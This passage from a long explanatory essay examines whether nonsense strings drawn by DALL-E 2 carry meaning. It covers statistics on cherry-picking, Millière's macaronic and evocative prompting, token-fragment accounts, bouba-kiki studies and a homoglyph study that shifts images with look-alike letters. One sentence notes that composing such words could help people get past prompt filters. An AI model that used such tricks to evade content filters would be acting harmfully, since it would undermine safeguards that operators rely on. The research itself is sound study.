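In a simple model, every picture shows one of ten equally common subjects. A subject named in advance has a 1.3% chance of appearing at least four times in a batch of ten pictures. The chance that any of the ten subjects does so is about 13%. With twenty meaningless strings and a batch for each, the chance that at least one string gives at least four pictures of the same subject is about 93%, compared with 23% if the subject is named in advance. Real pictures do not fall into ten equal classes, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

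The experimenter can also adjust how broad the concept is. The bug string, for example, does much better as a word for animals than for bugs. Doubling the breadth of a concept, from a base rate of 10% to one of 20%, raises the chance of at least four hits in ten pictures more than ninefold. This can happen without any cheating, because a person trying to describe ten mixed pictures will tend to find the description that covers the most.

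Daras and Dimakis have a partial defence. When lettering from a picture about vegetables then produces vegetables, as "Vicootes" did, the concept was in the original prompt, so nobody chose it afterwards. But this defence holds only if the experimenter would have accepted no other result, and they also accepted birds as the meaning of lettering from the same picture. In another case, the prompt was for whales talking about food and the lettering produced seafood, a combination of the two ideas that few people would have predicted.

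Experimenters can remove most of the problem by writing down the concept after seeing a first batch, then counting only a second batch as evidence. A coincidence in the first batch doesn't make a match in the second any more likely. Generating more pictures also helps. Forty hits in a hundred is the same success rate as four in ten, but at a base rate of 20%, chance alone would produce a rate at least that high about four times in a million, compared with 12% of the time for the small batch. Nine more batches for "tiboer" would have given sceptics much stronger evidence than a second string did.

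### A test that would decide the matter

In a proper experiment, the researchers would choose, say, thirty ordinary concepts, ask the model for pictures with writing about each, and copy out every string by a rule they had set in advance, including how to treat half-formed letters. They would keep all the strings and, before testing them, record the concept each should produce, which is the one in its original prompt. They could add a second prediction based on a first batch of pictures, as long as they then tested it on new ones.

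The control strings matter most. For each copied string, the researchers generate several others with the same length, a similar mix of letters and a similar number of tokens. They can scramble the letters of the original or use gibberish that people invent. The list should also include the English noun, to show what a successful result looks like, and a misspelling of it.

Every string then goes into the same prompts: alone, as a painting, as a cartoon and as a 3D render, with perhaps a hundred pictures for each. Raters who do not know which prompt produced a picture choose its subject from a list. Otherwise, a rater who expects a bird may see one in a blurred shape in the sky.

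The results would distinguish between the competing positions. If each string's pictures vary as much as pictures from different strings do, Hilton's guess is right and the strings have no effect. If the copied strings and the controls are equally likely to produce a consistent subject, Bach is right, and the lettering is no better a source of such strings than typing at random. If the copied strings produce the concept of their original prompt more often than the controls do, the lettering carries information, as Daras and Dimakis claim. If the subject also stays the same when the style changes, about as reliably as it does for the English noun, "vocabulary" would be a fair description.

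Researchers have used the parts of this design elsewhere. In *Unveiling the Dreams of Word Embeddings* (2015), participants looked at a picture that a program had generated for a word and chose between that word and a random alternative. The median share of votes for the correct word was 75%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers used exact binomial tests and corrected for the number of comparisons, which addresses the problem of trying twenty strings and reporting only the one that works. They also warned that the random alternative was sometimes related to the correct word by chance, so random controls need checking too.

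The closest experiment on nonsense words is by Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*. They built 648 nonsense words by a fixed rule, half from letters that people associate with sharp shapes and half from letters they associate with round ones. They scored the resulting pictures against a fixed list of twenty adjectives, such as "spiky" and "plump", and also asked people to work out which nonsense word had produced a picture. They had therefore chosen their strings and made their prediction before they generated the pictures. But they were studying whether the sounds of letters influence shapes in Stable Diffusion, so their experiment cannot show whether DALL-E 2's lettering names anything.

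Nobody appears to have published the full test for DALL-E 2. Millière came a little closer to it than the original paper by showing pictures that he had not hand-picked, but he composed his strings to evoke particular concepts.

### Whether anyone can still run it

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 to everyone in September 2022 and offered it to developers through its API from that November, so Snoswell's complaint about closed access no longer applied. For about three and a half years, anyone willing to pay for a few thousand pictures could have run the test and settled most of the dispute, but by then public attention had moved on to newer generators.

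A test in those years would not have exactly repeated the original, because OpenAI had changed the service. In September 2022 the company confirmed that DALL-E 2 was silently adding words to some prompts to vary the gender and race of the people it drew. The added words may make little difference to an English prompt, but they could change the subject of the picture when the prompt is a nonsense string whose images switch from bugs to grandmothers after a user adds one word.

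Almost no one can now rerun the original prompts on DALL-E 2. OpenAI removed the model from its programming interface in May 2026. ChatGPT kept a DALL-E tool for a few more months, but Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) reported that it was about to be removed too. OpenAI says that developers may "in some cases" be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but not whether this applies to DALL-E 2. The company never released the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run a copy), so a faithful repetition would need its cooperation.

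## The view that fragments of real words carry the meaning

Hilton had suggested that the bird string might resemble a scientific name, but he did not explain how a resemblance could affect the picture. In August 2022 the philosopher Raphaël Millière argued that the text encoder has learned associations for pieces of words in several languages, and that a nonsense word takes on the associations of its pieces.

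Bach treated the position of a string's embedding as an accident. If Millière is right, the position follows from the spelling, so someone who knows what the fragments are associated with should be able to predict what a string will produce, or compose a string for a chosen concept.

The way a token list is built makes this plausible. Suppose a photograph of a swift in the training data has a caption containing "Apodidae", the scientific name for the swift family. The name is too rare to have its own entry in the list, so the encoder receives it in pieces, and training adjusts the encoder until those pieces together give an embedding that fits the photograph. Common words with the same opening letters, such as "apology", probably have their own entries and don't use the piece "apo". So "apo" occurs mainly in rare words, and many of the rare words in internet captions are names of animals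 and plants.

### Two families of birds

An article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, suggests that "apoploe" may divide into "apo", "plo" and "e". "Apo" also begins "Apodidae", the swift family, and "plo" begins "Ploceidae", the weaver family. The idea was circulating on Twitter within days of Daras's first posts, and Snoswell mentioned the swifts in The Conversation.

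This view explains why the string produces images of birds even though an English speaker sees nothing birdlike in it. It also fits Daras's two spellings of the string's second word, "vesrreaitais" and "vesrreaitars". If "apo" and "plo" are what produce the birds, changing a letter near the end should make little difference.

The explanation is weakened by the fact that people found it after they knew the string produced birds. They were looking for bird names that begin with the right letters, and they had some 250 families to search. If the string had produced fish, the same search would have found Apogonidae, the cardinalfishes, and Plotosidae, the eeltail catfishes. For bees, it would have found the superfamily Apoidea.

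"Vicootes" contains "coot", the name of a common water bird, but Daras and Dimakis got vegetables from it. Nobody has offered an equally neat derivation for the vegetables. Daras and Dimakis considered whether their strings were misspelled words from other languages, which one of their prompts, "The word vegetables written in 10 languages", could naturally have produced. They searched for examples and found none.

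*DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* describes a version of the theory in which the pieces of the bug string appear with bugs half the time in the training data and with assorted animals the rest of the time. DALL-E 2 could turn this mixture into a mixture of pictures, because the prior chooses an image embedding at random and might land on a beetle in one picture and a lizard in the next. However, the figure of one half comes from the pictures that the theory is meant to explain. To check it independently, someone would have to count the pieces in the training captions, which OpenAI has not published.

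Janelle Shane's *Reading tea leaves*, on her blog AI Weirdness, gives a further reason for caution. Shane took the garbled labels from a picture of animals and entered them as prompts. "Callmas", the label on a pigeon, produced snails, pinecones and walnuts. The last syllable of "Christmas" might explain the pinecones and walnuts, but the snails would need a separate explanation.

Shane also tried "wltlttf", a string from an old program of hers that invented names for paint colours. It too produced a clear and identifiable set of pictures. The string contains no obvious piece of a real word, so fragments are apparently not always necessary. They may explain some nonsense words, while others may work through the kind of accident Bach described.

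### A fish word made to order

A better test is to start from the fragments and predict the picture. Rapha Gontijo Lopes, a research scientist at Google Brain, did this soon after the original claim. He attributed the reported effect mostly to how the system splits text. Analytics India Magazine's *When AI has a secret language* recounts that he used the names of two groups of fish from Wikipedia, Actinopterygii (the ray-finned fishes) and Placodermi (an extinct armoured group), to compose the prompt "placoactin knunfidg". DALL-E 2 consistently drew fish.

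Lopes chose the concept before he saw any pictures, so the objection about bird families doesn't apply. The pieces could also suggest things other than fish, since actin is a protein in muscle and the Actiniaria are sea anemones. However, the magazine doesn't report the number of pictures or mention any other strings he tried. It is also possible that pseudo-Latin in general tends to produce animals, some of them fish. A comparison string built the same way from two families of beetles would have helped to rule this out.

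### Words assembled from several languages

Millière developed the idea into a method he calls macaronic prompting, after the comic verse that mixes Latin with everyday speech. A macaronic prompt is a nonsense word made from pieces of several languages' words for the same thing.

His main example is "uccoisegeljaros", which produces birds. It begins with "ucc" from the Italian "uccelli", continues with "oise" from the French "oiseaux" and "gel" from the German "Vögel", and ends with "jaros" from the Spanish "pájaros". All four words mean "birds", and they look so different that the result is not a misspelling of any one of them. Other examples work in the same way (the brackets mark the letters left out):

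| Nonsense word | Subject | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| farpapmaripterling | Butterflies | far(falla), Italian; pap(illon), French; marip(osa), Spanish; (Schmet)terling, German |
| coniglapkaninc | Rabbits | conig(lio), Italian; lap(in), French; kaninc(hen), German |
| falaiscoglieklippantilado | Cliffs | falais(e), French; (s)coglie(ra), Italian; Klipp(e), German; (ac)antilado, Spanish |

Several of these pieces are ambiguous. "Gel" is a hair product, "far" and "lap" are ordinary English words, and "kaninc" looks more like "canine" than like anything to do with rabbits. But the pieces of each word share one association, which may be why the method works.

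Suppose that 1% of captions are about birds and that each piece of a nonsense word is five times as common in those captions as in the others. If the pieces are independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds that a caption is about birds by five, starting from 1 to 99. One piece raises the probability to about 5%, two to 20%, three to 56% and four to 86%. The encoder does not do this calculation, and the figures are assumptions, but the example shows how four pieces of weak evidence could together indicate a subject that none of them would indicate alone. It also suggests that words built from more languages should work more reliably, though Millière gives no success rates to check this against.

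### Whether DALL-E 2 knew the foreign words

The explanation works only if the generator has learned the foreign words. Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, measured this for 193 everyday nouns, such as "dog", "guitar" and "snow", in seven languages. They put each noun into a translation of "a photograph of ___" and generated ten pictures for each noun in each language.

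They scored the pictures in two ways, using CLIP embeddings and cosine similarity. In the first, they compared each of the ten pictures for, say, the Spanish noun with each of the ten for its English equivalent and averaged the hundred results. The English score compares the English pictures with one another, so it indicates roughly how high a score can be expected. The second measure compares the pictures with the English noun itself. The table gives both scores, multiplied by 100, for DALL-E 2 and for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

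| Language of the noun | DALL-E 2, against English pictures | DALL-E 2, against English noun | Stable Diffusion 1.4, against English pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.4, against English noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 27 | 69 | 26 |
| Spanish | 55 | 27 | 46 | 23 |
| German | 54 | 26 | 40 | 22 |
| Hebrew | 36 | 19 | 24 | 17 |

DALL-E 2's pictures for Spanish nouns matched the English nouns as well as its pictures for English ones did, and German was only slightly behind. This is good support for two of the four languages in "uccoisegeljaros". Saxon and Wang did not test French or Italian. DALL-E 2 probably knew those too, as both are common on the internet and Saxon and Wang describe its training as open-endedly multilingual. The lower scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 suggest that macaronic words should be less reliable there. (Millière also reports some success on a smaller generator,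 DALL-E mini.)

In this experiment, DALL-E 2 failed on the Hebrew word for "eye", consistently drawing desert or Mediterranean scenery instead. It had apparently learned where Hebrew captions come from better than what this word means. A piece of a foreign word might likewise suggest a country as well as a meaning. A macaronic word made from the words of four countries could then get its subject from its pieces even though they suggest conflicting settings.

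Learning a whole word is also different from learning its pieces. The token list is designed mostly for English text, so foreign words are less likely than English ones to have their own tokens. If the encoder receives "pájaros" in pieces, it has had to learn to associate those pieces with birds. That would make fragments of foreign words better material for nonsense words than fragments of common English words, which the encoder usually receives whole.

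### Sentences and English blends

Millière also placed macaronic words in English sentences. In "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling", the first invented word means "lizard" and combines parts of the German "Eidechse", the Italian "lucertola" and the Spanish "lagarto" with the ending of "lizard". The second means "butterfly". In "A farpapmaripterling lands on a feuilblathoja", the last word combines parts of the French, German and Spanish words for "leaf". According to Millière, DALL-E 2 can draw the scenes that such sentences describe.

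These sentences have the same limitation as Daras and Dimakis's example of birds eating bugs, because the English verb suggests part of the scene. Lizards eat insects, and a butterfly has to land on something. "A lizard reading a cliff" would have been a harder test.

The butterfly is still informative because its name differs between the two sentences. The first name starts with a Spanish fragment and has no French, while the second starts with an Italian fragment, includes French, and cuts the Spanish word differently. If both produce butterflies, the effect does not depend on one particular sequence of letters. Bach's explanation would require a separate coincidence for each spelling, whereas Millière's predicts that both will work.

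The method can also use a single language. Millière joins pieces of English words with similar meanings, as in "happeerful", from "happy" and "cheerful". People form words this way too, and "smog", from "smoke" and "fog", is now an ordinary noun.

English blends are weaker evidence than "uccoisegeljaros". An English reader can guess what "happeerful" means, so it is less surprising that an encoder trained on captions can interpret it too. Captions on the internet contain many typos, so an encoder that could not handle "cheerfull" would have done badly in training. A mood is also harder to verify in an image than an animal such as a rabbit, since people in generated pictures often smile even when the prompt doesn't specify it.

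### Where the cuts fall

In its strict form, the fragment explanation is about tokens, because the encoder has no access to letters. The fragment "gel" can carry the meaning of "Vögel" only if the nonsense word and the real word share a token. Someone composing a macaronic word should therefore cut the original words where the tokenizer splits them.

Millière found that words made from pieces cut without regard to token boundaries worked just as well as words made from pieces cut along them. He gives no rates for the two kinds, so there could be a moderate difference between them, but even rough equality counts against the strict account.

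Joining the pieces can also change the tokens. With the small token list built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the program splits "tile" into four single letters and "stone" into five. When the two words are joined, the "e" of "tile" and the "st" of "stone" merge into "est", a token that neither word had. A fragment's position also matters, because the list has separate entries for "est" in the middle of a word and "est" at the end. In "uccoisegeljaros", "jaros" is still at the end, but "gel", which ended the German word, is now in the middle.

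The account could still hold if badly cut words happen to share some tokens with the originals, which a researcher could check by running them through the public token list. Alternatively, the encoder may have learned to treat different splittings of similar spellings alike. Training could have encouraged this, because a typing error or a plural ending can change how a word divides without changing what the photograph shows. The associations would then belong to stretches of letters, which the encoder recovers indirectly from many combinations of tokens. This would bring the fragment explanation close to a theory of general resemblance, and Millière himself found that nonsense words can work by resembling a class of real words without containing any of them.

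Snoswell's observation in The Conversation that deleting single letters changed the pictures in specific ways, however, supports a token account, which would predict it because a single deletion can break up one piece of a word and leave the next intact. With the small list, "lowest" divides into "low" and "est·". Removing the "e" keeps "low" but splits the ending into single letters, while removing the "o" splits "low" and keeps "est·".

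Millière found that the exact division into tokens hardly mattered, but Snoswell found that one letter could matter a good deal. This may be because they used different kinds of strings. A macaronic word has three or four pieces with the same association, so if one is damaged the others remain. The bird string has at most two known pieces associated with birds, so losing either should have a larger effect. If so, deleting a letter from "apo" or "plo" should often remove the birds, deleting one from "vesrreaitais" usually should not, and "uccoisegeljaros" should still produce birds after most single-letter deletions. Snoswell's observation can't test this, because he does not report which letters he removed or what the pictures changed to.

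### How much one piece can contribute

Later work on Stable Diffusion gives a rough idea of how strong an association must be to appear in pictures. When Matsuhira and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two nouns, a noun with a 20% share of the mixture appeared in at least two of ten pictures for about 30% of the pairs. With a 30% share, it did so for 41% to 47% of pairs, and with a 40% share, for just over 70%.

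If pieces of a word behaved like this, the effects of four pieces that all pointed to birds would add up, but if each piece pointed to something different, none would be strong enough to appear reliably. The comparison is loose because Matsuhira and colleagues did not test macaronic words. They averaged the finished embeddings of real nouns, whereas the pieces of a macaronic word affect one another as the encoder processes them.

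Their results also show that two associations can either merge in one picture or alternate between pictures. At the midpoint, 62% of pairs gave merged pictures, while another 24% gave at least two pictures of each thing but no more than one that showed both. For that 24%, the generator alternated between the two subjects more than it merged them. The bug string's mixture of insects and other animals could be alternation too. The merged pictures varied in how they combined their subjects. A calf and a cave became a calf in a cave, while armour and a spider became an armoured spider.

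If fragments carry the meaning, a word made from two pieces for "bird" and two for "cliff" should produce birds on cliffs, or birds in some pictures and cliffs in others. Replacing the cliff pieces with bird pieces one at a time should make the cliffs disappear gradually. There would be no reason to expect a gradual change if the whole string's position in the embedding space were accidental. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

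### Composed strings and found strings

Making macaronic words and copying strings from garbled lettering both need only access to the prompt box. To make a macaronic word, a person chooses a subject, looks it up in a few dictionaries and joins pieces of the words found there. Someone who searches the lettering for strings has no such control over the subject, as the birds from the farmers' picture show. This control also matters for prompt filters, since people trying to get past one have a particular subject in mind.

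Macaronic words are better evidence for the same reason. Researchers choose the concept before generating any pictures, so they can't rename it to suit the result. Butterflies are also a narrow subject that gibberish should rarely produce by chance.

Millière's evidence doesn't show how many words he composed before settling on those in his table. He states that he did not cherry-pick his samples, but this means only that the pictures shown for a word are representative of what it produces. If nineteen of twenty words worked, the method is reliable and fragments strongly influence the pictures, but if only four worked, most combinations of fragments fail and some other factor, perhaps length or the particular languages used, must distinguish the successes.

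Even a high success rate would leave the original strings partly unexplained. It would show that pieces of real words can determine what DALL-E 2 draws, which would make it more credible that "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produces birds because it resembles the scientific names for swifts and weavers. But nobody seems to have identified pieces of "Vicootes" that go with vegetables, or pieces of "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" that go with seafood.

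## The view that the look and sound of a word carry the meaning

"Woldenbüchel" is a made-up name that many people who know a little German would guess belongs to a village in Germany or Austria. When Millière gave DALL-E 2 the name, it drew what look like typical views of such a village. He calls this evocative prompting, which uses a nonsense word that resembles a class of real words, such as place names, without containing any of them. His macaronic words, by contrast, contain pieces of the words for one particular thing.

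If resemblance is enough, a model could link a string to a subject by its general spelling, much as a reader can tell that a word is Italian or medical without knowing what it means. It would then matter less that nobody has found pieces of vegetable names in "Vicootes".

### Invented species, medicines and towns

Biologists give every species a two-part Latin name, and Millière found that invented names in this style reliably produced pictures of organisms. He had similar success with names that sound like medicines, such as "vacyloraxin" and "walbotricypofen", and with names that sound like towns. He could also narrow the subject by attaching Latin endings to pieces of English words:

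| Nonsense word | What it resembles | What DALL-E 2 drew |
|---|---|---|
| Woldenbüchel | A German place name | A German or Austrian village |
| Valtorigiano | An Italian place name | An old Italian town |
| Beaussoncour | A French place name | A historic French town |
| scariosus ferocianensis | A species name, with "scary" and "ferocious" | Scorpions and other creepy-crawlies |
| cutiosus adorablensis | A species name, with "cute" and "adorable" | Cute mammals |
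| watosus swimensis | A species name, with "water" and "swim" | Aquatic animals |
| flyosus wingensis | A species name, with "fly" and "wing" | Flying insects |

In the last four rows, the Latin endings seem to indicate the class and the English pieces narrow it down, though not to a single subject. "Flyosus wingensis" would fit a bird, a bat or an insect equally well, and its spelling doesn't explain why DALL-E 2 drew insects.

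Millière acknowledges that the method offers no principled way to compose a string for a chosen subject and that it mostly yields "vague associations" with broad classes. He tried three kinds of names as a proof of concept and gives no success rates, but he expects the method to work for other fields with a distinctive vocabulary.

This vagueness fits Daras and Dimakis's bug string rather well. "Contarra" and "luryca" could pass for Latin, and the string produced many kinds of animals, about half of them bugs, which is roughly what one would expect from a string that resembles a species name but not the name of any particular species. The bird string fits less well. Its Latin look could explain why DALL-E 2 drew an organism, but not why it drew a bird every time.

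### Whether resemblance is different from fragments

Because CLIP's text encoder works with tokens, the resemblance view is close to the fragment view. The two differ mainly in how much a piece of a word reveals. "Ucc", from the Italian "uccelli", points to birds. The ending "-ensis", which means "from" a place, occurs in the names of moths, orchids and fish, so it indicates only that a caption probably names an organism.

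Millière's examples don't clearly distinguish between the two views. Büchel is a real village in western Germany, "val" is Italian for "valley" and begins many place names, and "Beaussoncour" contains the French words "beau" and "cour". "Walbotricypofen" ends almost like "ibuprofen", and related drugs are deliberately given similar endings. A supporter of the fragment view could therefore cite all of these names as evidence.

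Millière wonders where the boundary lies, and whether a model responds more to the pieces of a string or to its overall form. To test this, a program could invent names with the letter patterns of Italian towns and reject any that shares a token of three or more letters with a real one. If DALL-E 2 still drew Italian towns, overall resemblance would be enough without recognisable fragments. If it didn't, the names called "evocative" would work only through fragments that point to a class.

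### What people do with nonsense words

People also find meaning in words they have never seen or heard. Linguists call a connection between a word's sound and its meaning "sound symbolism". In English, some words beginning with "cr", such as "crush", "crunch" and "crackle", suggest something brittle, and some beginning with "gl", such as "glitter" and "gleam", suggest light.

The best-known example is the bouba-kiki effect. In a 2001 experiment cited in *What does Kiki look like?* (Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven, 2024), about 95% of people matched "kiki" to a jagged shape and "bouba" to a rounded one. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had described the same preference in 1929 with the words "takete" and "maluma". Later researchers found it across many cultures and writing systems, and even in infants.

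The classic version of the test is lenient because it shows people two shapes and two names, each pair differing in one obvious way, which encourages them to match shapes to names. Verhoef and colleagues therefore favour a stricter version, in which people see one shape at a time and make up a word for it. People show the preference in this version too.

People may agree on more than shapes. *Signal in Noise* (Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people working independently interpreted nonsense words such as "horgous" similarly. A nonsense word can therefore mean something to people, in a weak sense, before anyone has used it.

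### Sharp and round words in Stable Diffusion

Alper and Averbuch-Elor used their 648 nonsense words to test whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion have similar associations. Each word has three syllables, and the last repeats the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". The sharp words use the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x with the vowels e and i. The round words use b, d, g, m, n and l with o and u. Both groups also use the vowel a, so each has 6 × 3 = 18 syllables and 18 × 18 = 324 words.

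To measure sharpness, they added the CLIP embeddings of ten adjectives such as "jagged" and subtracted the embeddings of ten adjectives such as "chubby". The result is a vector that points from "round" towards "sharp". A word's score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the word's embedding. For CLIP, they took the embedding of a prompt containing the word, such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object". For Stable Diffusion, they generated 50 pictures from the prompt and averaged their embeddings.

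A randomly chosen sharp word scores higher than a randomly chosen round word 77% of the time with CLIP and 74% of the time with Stable Diffusion, compared with 50% by chance. The famous pair, "kiki" and "bouba", did better than most, with "kiki" ranking 80 percentile points above "bouba" in Stable Diffusion's scores.

These results have two weaknesses. The prompt already specifies an object of a certain shape, so the nonsense word only has to influence which kind of shape appears. That is much easier than producing birds when nothing else in the prompt suggests them. CLIP was also used to judge pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated using a CLIP text encoder, so the two could share a bias that a person looking at the pictures would not see.

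Alper and Averbuch-Elor checked for such a bias by running a standard corner-counting program on all 32,400 pictures. Pictures for sharp words averaged 12.75 corners, and those for round words averaged 11.47. With so many pictures, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 11%, which a viewer would hardly notice in a single pair.

They also showed people pairs of pictures and asked which nonsense word went with which. With "kiki" and "bouba", 100 participants chose correctly 73% of the time. With other words from the two groups, 75 participants chose correctly 55% of the time. A regression that allows for differences between people and questions gives higher estimates, 89% and 78%, but the raw figures better show how often a viewer would guess right. The 75 participants gave 1,500 answers, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the 55%. But those answers covered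 only 40 pairs of pictures, and a few easy pairs could have raised the average.

The models more likely learned the effect from ordinary English words than from articles about it. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion captions from the dataset behind these models and found only twelve that mentioned both "kiki" and "bouba". One of their round words, "donudo", produced pictures reminiscent of doughnuts. They removed such near-matches from the survey of other words, but the scores for all 648 words include them.

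An encoder may not need pictures to learn this pattern. Alper and Averbuch-Elor ran the same test on four encoders that had learned from text alone. The two larger ones separated sharp words from round ones 76% and 74% of the time, about as well as CLIP, while the two smaller ones were close to chance. A large enough encoder can apparently learn the pattern from the spelling of English words for round and sharp things.

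### Tests that found much less

Verhoef and colleagues reversed the test by showing four models a shape and measuring how well each of a set of nonsense syllables fitted it. Two of the models, BLIP2 and ViLT, showed no bouba-kiki effect. CLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed it when only the best-fitting syllable counted, but in CLIP the effect disappeared when the researchers considered all the syllables' scores. When GPT-4o could make up a two-syllable word, it produced "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for a jagged shape and 13 times for a curved one.

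In a follow-up, *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025), the same group tested two versions of CLIP. They counted a success only when a model chose a fitting label for both the round and the jagged shape in a pair. The models succeeded about 80% of the time with real adjectives such as "sharp" and "curved", but did not consistently beat chance with nonsense words. A second method, which maps the parts of a picture that contribute most to a score, showed no clear effect either.

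These failures may partly reflect the choice of model. The CLIP that Verhoef and colleagues used in 2024 has 151 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the text encoder alone in Alper and Averbuch-Elor's version has 340 million. If the pattern appears only in larger text-only encoders, size may matter in CLIP too. The spelling of the syllables could also have contributed. Verhoef and colleagues wrote some of their round vowels as "oh" and "ah", and they point out that a model might treat the h as a separate token with a sharp association.

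A more fundamental objection is that Alper and Averbuch-Elor may have measured the vocabulary of English rather than a link between sound and shape. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that Iida and Funakura repeated the experiment in 2024 with Japanese models and found no effect, though Japanese speakers show a very strong one. In Japanese, p often occurs in words for round things, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby) and "puyo-puyo" (fat), but the experiment counts it as a sharp letter.

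This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether models connect sounds with shapes as people do, but less of one for the explanation of nonsense words in image generators. An encoder that has learned how English spells its words for round things will push "bodubo" towards round pictures, whatever the reason for those spellings. The failed tests also started from a picture and looked for a word, while a generator makes a picture from text.

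### Gibberish in models that only read text

Chu and colleagues studied much less orderly strings using CharacterBERT, a language model that builds its embedding of a word from the word's letters. They gave it 40,000 common English words, 40,000 random strings of similar length and 20,000 pronounceable nonsense words. They then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and drew an axis from the random strings to the real words. On a scale from 0 to 1 along this axis, the median position was 0.17 for random strings, 0.50 for pronounceable nonsense and 0.75 for real words.

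Chu and colleagues chose the axis because it separates real words from random strings, so that separation is expected. The more informative result is that pronounceable nonsense falls between the two, with no sharp boundary on either side. When they had a program label each pronounceable nonsense string as either a word or gibberish, it labeled 12,894 of the 20,000 strings as words, including "flought".

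Nonsense strings ending in "s" also formed their own cluster, closer to real words than most gibberish, presumably because "s" marks the plural in English. A single familiar letter in the right place can evidently shift the embedding of a meaningless string. However, the axis reflects how word-like a string is, not what it might be about, and CLIP's encoder does not receive letters as CharacterBERT does. The study makes it plausible that a nonsense word's spelling affects its embedding in an orderly way, but it doesn't explain why such a word would produce a picture of a bird.

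In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) come closer to studying meaning. They used people's ratings of how strongly nearly 40,000 English words relate to eleven kinds of experience. Six were senses, including hearing, taste and awareness of the inside of one's own body, and five were actions with parts of the body, such as the hands. They trained a small network, SENSE, to predict these ratings from the embeddings of BERT, a language model trained only on text. Then they applied SENSE to invented words and picked the twelve with the highest predicted ratings for each kind of experience.

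In a survey, 281 students saw seven nonsense words at a time and chose the three that best fitted one kind of experience, such as hearing. SENSE had rated three of the seven highly for that kind of experience. For six of the eleven kinds, students tended to choose words more often when SENSE had rated them higher. The correlation was 0.73 for inner bodily sensation, 0.69 for hearing and 0.56 for sight. Gupta and colleagues found no significant relation for the other five, including touch and smell.

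These correlations are probably higher than they would be for nonsense words in general, because each question mixed high-rated and low-rated words and left out most of those in between, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

The examples also suggest a simpler explanation than sound symbolism for why the students and the model agreed. Both may have associated the nonsense words with the same real words. "Crilollering", which SENSE linked to hearing, contains all of "hollering" except the h. "Sweadles", which it linked to the hands, is two letters away from "swaddles". Gupta and colleagues excluded any string within one letter of a dictionary word, but that did not remove these two.

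Gupta and colleagues also looked for chunks of letters that carry an association on their own. For inner bodily sensation, the model's ratings of the chunks correlated with the students' choices (0.63). One chunk that made students more likely to choose a word was "tion", which ends many English words for feelings and states, such as "frustration" and "exhaustion". For hearing, they found no such correlation, so people and models can agree about a whole word without agreeing about its pieces. All the participants were students at one university, and all the words followed English spelling.

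### Pictures for words that sound like other words

Matsuhira and colleagues want generators to do on purpose what DALL-E 2 seems to do by accident. Their goal is to produce, for any nonsense word, a picture that people would find natural for it, which could help with naming brands or with research on how people understand words. They assume that people connect a nonsense word with the real words it sounds like. Their example is "calve", which they place between "calf" and "cave". (It is in fact an English verb, but few people would think of a picture for it.)

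Their system replaces CLIP's text encoder with one they trained to place a nonsense word near real words that sound similar, so it is not evidence that an ordinary encoder does the same. An ordinary encoder never receives pronunciations, so it can detect that two words sound alike only to the extent that they share tokens or appear with similar pictures.

A nonsense word between two real words should ideally give a picture that combines both, which is why Matsuhira and colleagues first tested how well Stable Diffusion merges two ordinary nouns. Their mixtures of nouns A and B follow the formula

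e = r × e(A) + (1 − r) × e(B),

where r is the share of A. At the midpoint, where r is 0.5, 62% of the pairs gave merged pictures. A looser test, which also accepts the two things in separate pictures, puts the figure at 86%. "Candle" and "pool" passed in this way. Over all the proportions from 0.1 to 0.9, the figures fell to 39% and 47%.

The experiment used mixtures of real nouns, and the embedding that CLIP computes for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may not lie between those of any two nouns. The experiment therefore only suggests why a nonsense word whose spelling recalls two subjects about equally might yield a mixture of them.

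### One letter from another alphabet

A Greek capital alpha looks exactly like a Latin A, but computers treat them as different characters, and CLIP's token list has a different token for each. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) replaced single letters in ordinary prompts with such look-alikes, called homoglyphs.

Given the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" with the first letter swapped for the Greek alpha, DALL-E 2 drew four pictures of cities with traditional Greek architecture, and two of them looked like Athens. With the Scandinavian letter Å instead, it drew cities beside the water, much like Bergen or Trondheim. In prompts for portraits, replacing an "o" with a Korean or Arabic character changed the faces, clothing and jewellery to match stereotypes of the culture. The rest of each prompt was plain English,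 and the altered word was often one that adds little meaning, such as "a" or "of".

Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder. They found that the embeddings of Greek characters lie closer to words about Greek culture than those of Latin characters do, by 1.81 standard deviations. The corresponding figures for four other scripts ranged from 1.07 to 1.86. The researchers also added the difference between the embeddings of Latin and foreign characters to the embedding of an unaltered English prompt, and the pictures shifted towards the culture associated with the foreign characters.

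They then retrained only the encoder, for 500 steps, to treat five look-alike letters as their Latin counterparts, which removed nearly all the effect. This is stronger evidence than anyone has for the bird string, because they changed the suspected cause and the pictures changed with it.

A likely explanation is that in mostly English training captions, Greek letters appear mainly beside pictures of Greek things. For the same reason, a letter that two cultures use can be ambiguous. The character "ọ" belongs to the Vietnamese alphabet and to those of several African languages, and it shifted DALL-E 2's pictures towards Vietnam and Stable Diffusion's towards Africa. Struppek and colleagues found no significant association for any of the five scripts in a CLIP encoder trained on about a hundred languages. Mock-Latin endings may work the same way as the Greek alpha, since they too occur mostly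 in captions for one kind of picture.

### How far people and models agree

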